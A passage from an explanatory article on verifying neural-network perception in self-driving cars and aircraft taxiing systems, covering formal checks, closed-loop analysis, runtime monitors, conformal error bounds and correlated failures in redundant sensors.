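The car drove at 20 mph (32 km/h), with a distance $L$ of 3.0 m between its axles and 67 cm to spare on each side. The team set $T$ to 1.85 s after comparing the formula with drives on the highway. With these values, the largest acceptable error is about 0.84 degrees. At 108 km/h, it would be only about 0.07 degrees by the same formula.

For each of two roads, the team trained one network on clear conditions only and one on all four conditions. A network passed the formal check if the disturbance could not raise its average steering error along the route above the limit. The units in this table compute $\max(0, \cdot)$, as in the example above.

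| Road and training | Units | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, clear only | 5,152 | Stayed in lane, passed check | Left lane, not passed | Left lane, not passed |
| Highway, all conditions | 15,456 | Stayed in lane, passed check | Stayed in lane, passed check | Stayed in lane, passed check |
| City road, clear only | 50,944 | Left lane, not passed | Left lane, not passed | Left lane, not passed |
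| City road, all conditions | 101,888 | Stayed in lane, not passed | Stayed in lane, not passed | Stayed in lane, passed check |

The check agreed with the simulated drives in 10 of 12 cases, and each calculation took a few minutes. In the other two, the check was stricter than the drive because it let the fog or darkness vary from place to place, and it found combinations that would exceed the limit by about 20%.

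But passing the check doesn't prove that the car will stay in its lane. The proof covers the network's output, while the step from steering error to lane position relies on an average and a fitted constant. On the city road in low sun, a car using a network that passed the check strayed by 67 cm, which was all the room it had.

Ghalan and colleagues also report failures at intermediate strengths of fog and low sun. For the city network trained on clear conditions, the calculated error was 0.69 of the limit in full fog but 1.01 at 41% strength. In low sun, it was 0.37 at full strength but 1.87 at 60%. The car left its lane on every lap in both conditions, but it drove those laps at full strength, where the calculated error was within the limit. The intermediate failures therefore don't fully explain the lane departures, as the team suggests they do. Perhaps the car drifted to positions from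 which the verifier had no images. The team plans driving tests at the intermediate strengths.

In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019) used a second network to tackle the specification problem. The main network, from Audi, suggests where the car should head next. They trained a small classifier to recognise "the road bends strongly to the right" from values in the main network's late layers, then analysed only the layers after that point. They could prove, under certain conditions, that the network never suggests steering far to the left on such a bend. They could not prove that it never suggests going straight on, which would also take the car off the road.

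Even the successful proof holds only under two conditions. The classifier must recognise every right-hand bend, because the proof doesn't cover bends it misses. The values inside the network must also stay within the ranges recorded during training, on one stretch of the German A9 motorway. The car can check the second condition while driving, but not the first.

### TaxiNet and the whole control loop

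A wrong estimate in one image may do no harm if the next one is right. Researchers therefore use closed-loop analysis to check whether a vehicle stays on course over many cycles of perception and steering. Much of this work has used TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway or runway. Its network estimates the aircraft's heading and distance from the centreline using images from a camera on the wing, and a controller steers the aircraft back towards the line. The task resembles lane keeping with one line, at low speed and without junctions.

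In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) replaced the camera and the network with a table of how often the network makes each kind of error. They built the table from 11,108 images with known answers, sorting an aircraft's position into five classes and its heading into three. When the aircraft was pointing straight ahead, the network reported its heading correctly in 67.5% of images, as left in 30.4% and as right in 2.1%.

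A program called a model checker then combines these error rates with the steering rules and a simple model of the aircraft's motion to calculate the probability that the aircraft ends up more than 8 m from the centreline or turned by more than 35 degrees. For example, an aircraft that starts centred and straight has a 27% chance of turning right unnecessarily, mainly because the network has misread its heading. It then has a 3.7% chance of turning right again, and in this simplified model two right turns exceed the 35-degree limit. The chance of failing this way within two steps is 0.27 × 0.037, or about 1%.

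The team also tested a guard that rejects an image if values inside the network match patterns associated with large errors. The guard passed 82.1% of the images and cut the chance of failure over two steps to about 0.4%. After a rejection, the system takes another image, and in their model it aborts after ten rejections in a row. That would happen about once in 30 million attempts if rejections were independent, but it would probably happen more often in practice because glare that spoils one image will probably spoil the next.

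Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the images are representative and that conditions do not change. Their model also treats each error as independent of the previous one, which leaves out the long runs of errors that are most dangerous. The network never mistook a left heading for a right one in 2,101 images, but by the rule of three the true rate of that error could still be as high as one in 700.

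In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) analysed a network that steers an aircraft using runway images. They trained a second network to generate the runway image for any position and heading, then joined it to the control network. The combined network's inputs are the position, the heading and two numbers that vary the image's appearance. They divided the positions and headings into 16,384 cells and bounded the steering in each. They proved that the controller keeps the aircraft on the runway from most starting points. If the aircraft starts within 10 degrees of the runway's direction, it gets close to the centre within 16 seconds.

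The guarantee covers only images that the generator can produce, and the generator was trained on simulated images of a 200 m stretch of one runway. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) reports that the original colour images were 200 by 360 pixels, while the proof used grey images of 8 by 16. That reduces each image from 216,000 numbers to 128. The proof also allows the aircraft to stray up to 10 m from the centreline, whereas Boeing required TaxiNet to keep it within 1.5 m, according to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020).

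In 2026 Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett at Stanford extended this approach to a simulated car that brakes for a stationary obstacle (*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*). They divided the starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. Using greyscale images of 32 by 32 pixels, they proved the car safe in 6,536 cells and found failures in the other 3,464. Most of these failures are not perception errors, because the study's braking figures imply that about 32% of the starting conditions leave too little room to stop even at full braking. An earlier method had left 38% of the cells undecided, and settling all of them took 1,043 hours on a graphics processor.

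The computing time needed for verification depends heavily on the type of network. In ten processor-hours with colour images, the team verified 120 cells for a convolutional network, 55 for one of similar size that uses attention, and 10 for a larger attention network. Many of today's map models rely on attention and have to output dozens of lines rather than a single distance. Akinwande and colleagues also point out that there is no formal guarantee that their generated images correspond to those from a real camera.

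### Checking the lane while driving

A car can at least reject lane estimates that make no physical sense. If the estimated lane on a motorway bends with a radius of 50 m, a car following it at 30 m/s would need a sideways acceleration of $30^2/50 = 18$ m/s², far more than ordinary tyres can provide.

In *Certified Control*, Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) describe a monitor of this kind, built at MIT and the Toyota Research Institute. The main software submits its two lane lines and the camera image. The monitor checks that the lines are parallel and about the right distance apart, 12 feet (3.66 m) on a US freeway. It then uses simple edge and brightness filters to check that the image contains markings at the submitted positions. Checking a proposed line is much easier than finding one, so the monitor can be small enough to verify. On recorded drives with OpenPilot, it caught several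 lane-detection errors, all of which OpenPilot corrected within a few seconds.

The old white lines at a roadworks site would pass both tests because they are parallel, the right distance apart and clearly visible. The unusually wide highway lane that confused MIT's race car would fail the width test even if the software had found it correctly.

The same project had more success with lidar, where the requirement is physical. If laser points cover the path ahead densely enough and all lie beyond a certain distance, no object larger than the gaps between the points can be closer than that. Jackson and colleagues formally verified the code that checks this, but not the lane monitor.

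They argue that a conventional monitor, which interprets the sensor data itself, cannot be simple enough to verify while also catching nearly all dangers and avoiding needless interventions. A simple lidar monitor might brake if 10% of the laser points are close, but falling snow would set it off. Raising the threshold to 90% would prevent those false alarms, but the monitor would miss a motorcycle. Telling snow from a motorcycle takes more complicated software, which is harder to verify.

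### Detection and false alarms

Trained monitors face the same trade-off. Xu, Ju and Wagner (2021), in *Model-Agnostic Defense for Lane Detection against Adversarial Attack*, trained a small network to check each detected lane line for signs of deliberate manipulation. *TRIM* (2026) describes a monitor for 3D object detection, rather than lane detection, that uses statistics of the network's internal values over several frames.

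| Monitor | Share of errors or attacks caught | Share of good cases wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, false lane lines | 90–98% | Up to 5% |
| *TRIM*, object detection | 50% | 24% |
| *TRIM*, object detection | 90% | 64% |
| *TRIM*, object detection | 95% | 76% |

Even a 5% false-alarm rate is high when errors are rare. If one frame in 1,000 contains an error, a monitor that catches 90% of errors and flags 5% of good frames raises about 55 false alarms for every error it catches. At ten frames a second, it raises a false alarm about every two seconds.

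The car could wait for three alarms in a row before reacting. If false alarms were independent, this would reduce them to one every 13 minutes, but they tend to come in runs, so the real benefit would be smaller. The car would also travel 9 m at motorway speed while it waited. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) treats this as a trade-off between detection delay and the average time between false alarms, since a stricter limit on false alarms usually means a longer delay.

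Many monitors detect unfamiliar input rather than wrong output. They may flag an unusual kerb that the network handles well, and may miss the error when the network draws the old layout of a street it has memorised, because only a few new cones look unfamiliar.

### Error bounds and the new city

Conformal prediction gives the car an error bound that holds at a chosen rate. The developer runs the finished network on $n$ examples that it did not train on and records how far each lane estimate is from the truth. The method then sorts the errors and takes number $k$ in the list as the bound:

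$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

The brackets mean rounding up, and $\alpha$ is the share of future errors that may exceed the bound. With 99 examples and $\alpha = 0.1$, $k$ is 90. If the 90th smallest error is 30 cm, the car reports each lane line's position as its estimate plus or minus 30 cm, and the true line should lie within that range at least 90% of the time.

This works for any network, however inaccurate, because it relies only on ranks. If the next error comes from the same source as the other 99, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all of them are sorted, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. This assumes exchangeability, which means that shuffling the order of the examples would not change their joint probability.

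A new city can break that assumption. If its lane markings are more worn, 30% of the errors might exceed 30 cm, but the car would still report the same bound as if it held 90% of the time. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, reduced this loss of coverage on image-classification tests, though the answers became less precise. *Adapting Prediction Sets to Distribution Shifts Without Labels* (2024) notes that earlier methods that work without correct answers from the new setting assume the shift is easy to handle. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains other methods, which keep adjusting the bound as correct answers arrive. A car might get such answers a few seconds late, when it reaches a line and can measure it up close, but not if the paint is missing.

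The bound can be misleading even in a familiar city, because 90% is an average. If the bound holds 98% of the time on motorways, which make up 80% of the driving, and 58% of the time on city streets, the overall rate is still 90%. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) warns that overall coverage does not guarantee coverage within each group. A developer could calibrate separately for each type of road, but would need enough examples of each.

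The rate is also an average over calibration sets, while a car uses only one. *Distribution-Free Probabilistic Environmental Control Barrier Functions with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control* (2026) handles this by raising the target slightly. With 1,000 independent examples, a developer who wants to be 99% confident of at least 90% coverage would set the bound at about the 95% point of the list.

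Acting on the bound can change the data too. If the car slows down or moves over when the bound is large, its cameras record different images from those used for calibration. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) shows how updating a controller's safety margins can invalidate the guarantee they are based on, and adds a correction.

Very small error rates again require many test miles. For a bound that fails at most once in a million cases, the formula needs at least 999,999 examples, which should come from different places.

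### Two channels that fail together

Two perception systems that each fail once in 10,000 cases would fail together once in 100 million if their failures were independent. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, give the chance of a joint failure as approximately

$$p_{\text{both}} \approx \rho p + p^2$$

where $p$ is each system's failure rate and $\rho$ is the correlation between their failures, from 0 for none to 1 for complete.

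| Correlation | Both fail about once in |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 million cases |
| 0.01 | 1 million cases |
| 0.6 | 17,000 cases |

Even a correlation of 0.01 between errors removes 99% of the expected benefit. Gottschalk and colleagues measured much higher correlations in pairs of networks that classified small images of letters, animals and vehicles. The correlation was between 0.71 and 0.74 when both networks trained on the same data, and between 0.57 and 0.66 when they trained on separate data. Using different network designs made almost no difference. In another test, networks given views of the same 3D digits from different directions had less correlated errors, but the errors were still far from independent.

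These networks were wrong in roughly 10% to 34% of cases, so the correlations between their errors may not apply to systems that fail once in 10,000. A camera and a lidar also differ far more than two views of a digit, so their errors may be less correlated. But independence still has to be measured, and Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that proving the correlation is low enough takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly.

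*Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) reports that, in experiments, separately developed programs without machine learning also failed together more often than they would if their failures were independent. Pairing a learned lane finder with a hand-coded one may still help because their weaknesses differ, but worn lane markings could cause both to fail.

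It also matters whether the two systems make the same mistake. The car can detect a conflict if one reports a lane to the left and the other a lane to the right, but if both follow the old white lines through roadworks, it won't detect the error because they agree.

### After the alarm

An alarm is useful only if the car can then respond safely. Jackson and colleagues consider emergency braking on an empty highway clearly unacceptable. They also see handing control to a human as a problem, because people who supervise an automated car become less attentive over time. A handover also requires a supervisor on board, which a driverless taxi doesn't have.

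The system can take another image, as the TaxiNet guard does, which helps if the disturbance is brief. It can also slow down, which gives it more time and makes any crash less severe. If the problem lasts, the car has to stop. Pulling onto the shoulder requires locating the road edge, which the car may no longer be able to do. Stopping in the lane requires less information but is dangerous on a motorway.

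During the stop, the car may have to rely on its last good estimate of the road. If that estimate extends only 30 m ahead, as the standard test area for map models does, a car braking at 3 m/s² can stop within it from speeds up to about 48 km/h. At higher speeds, the car needs a longer view, a stored map or a second system that still works.
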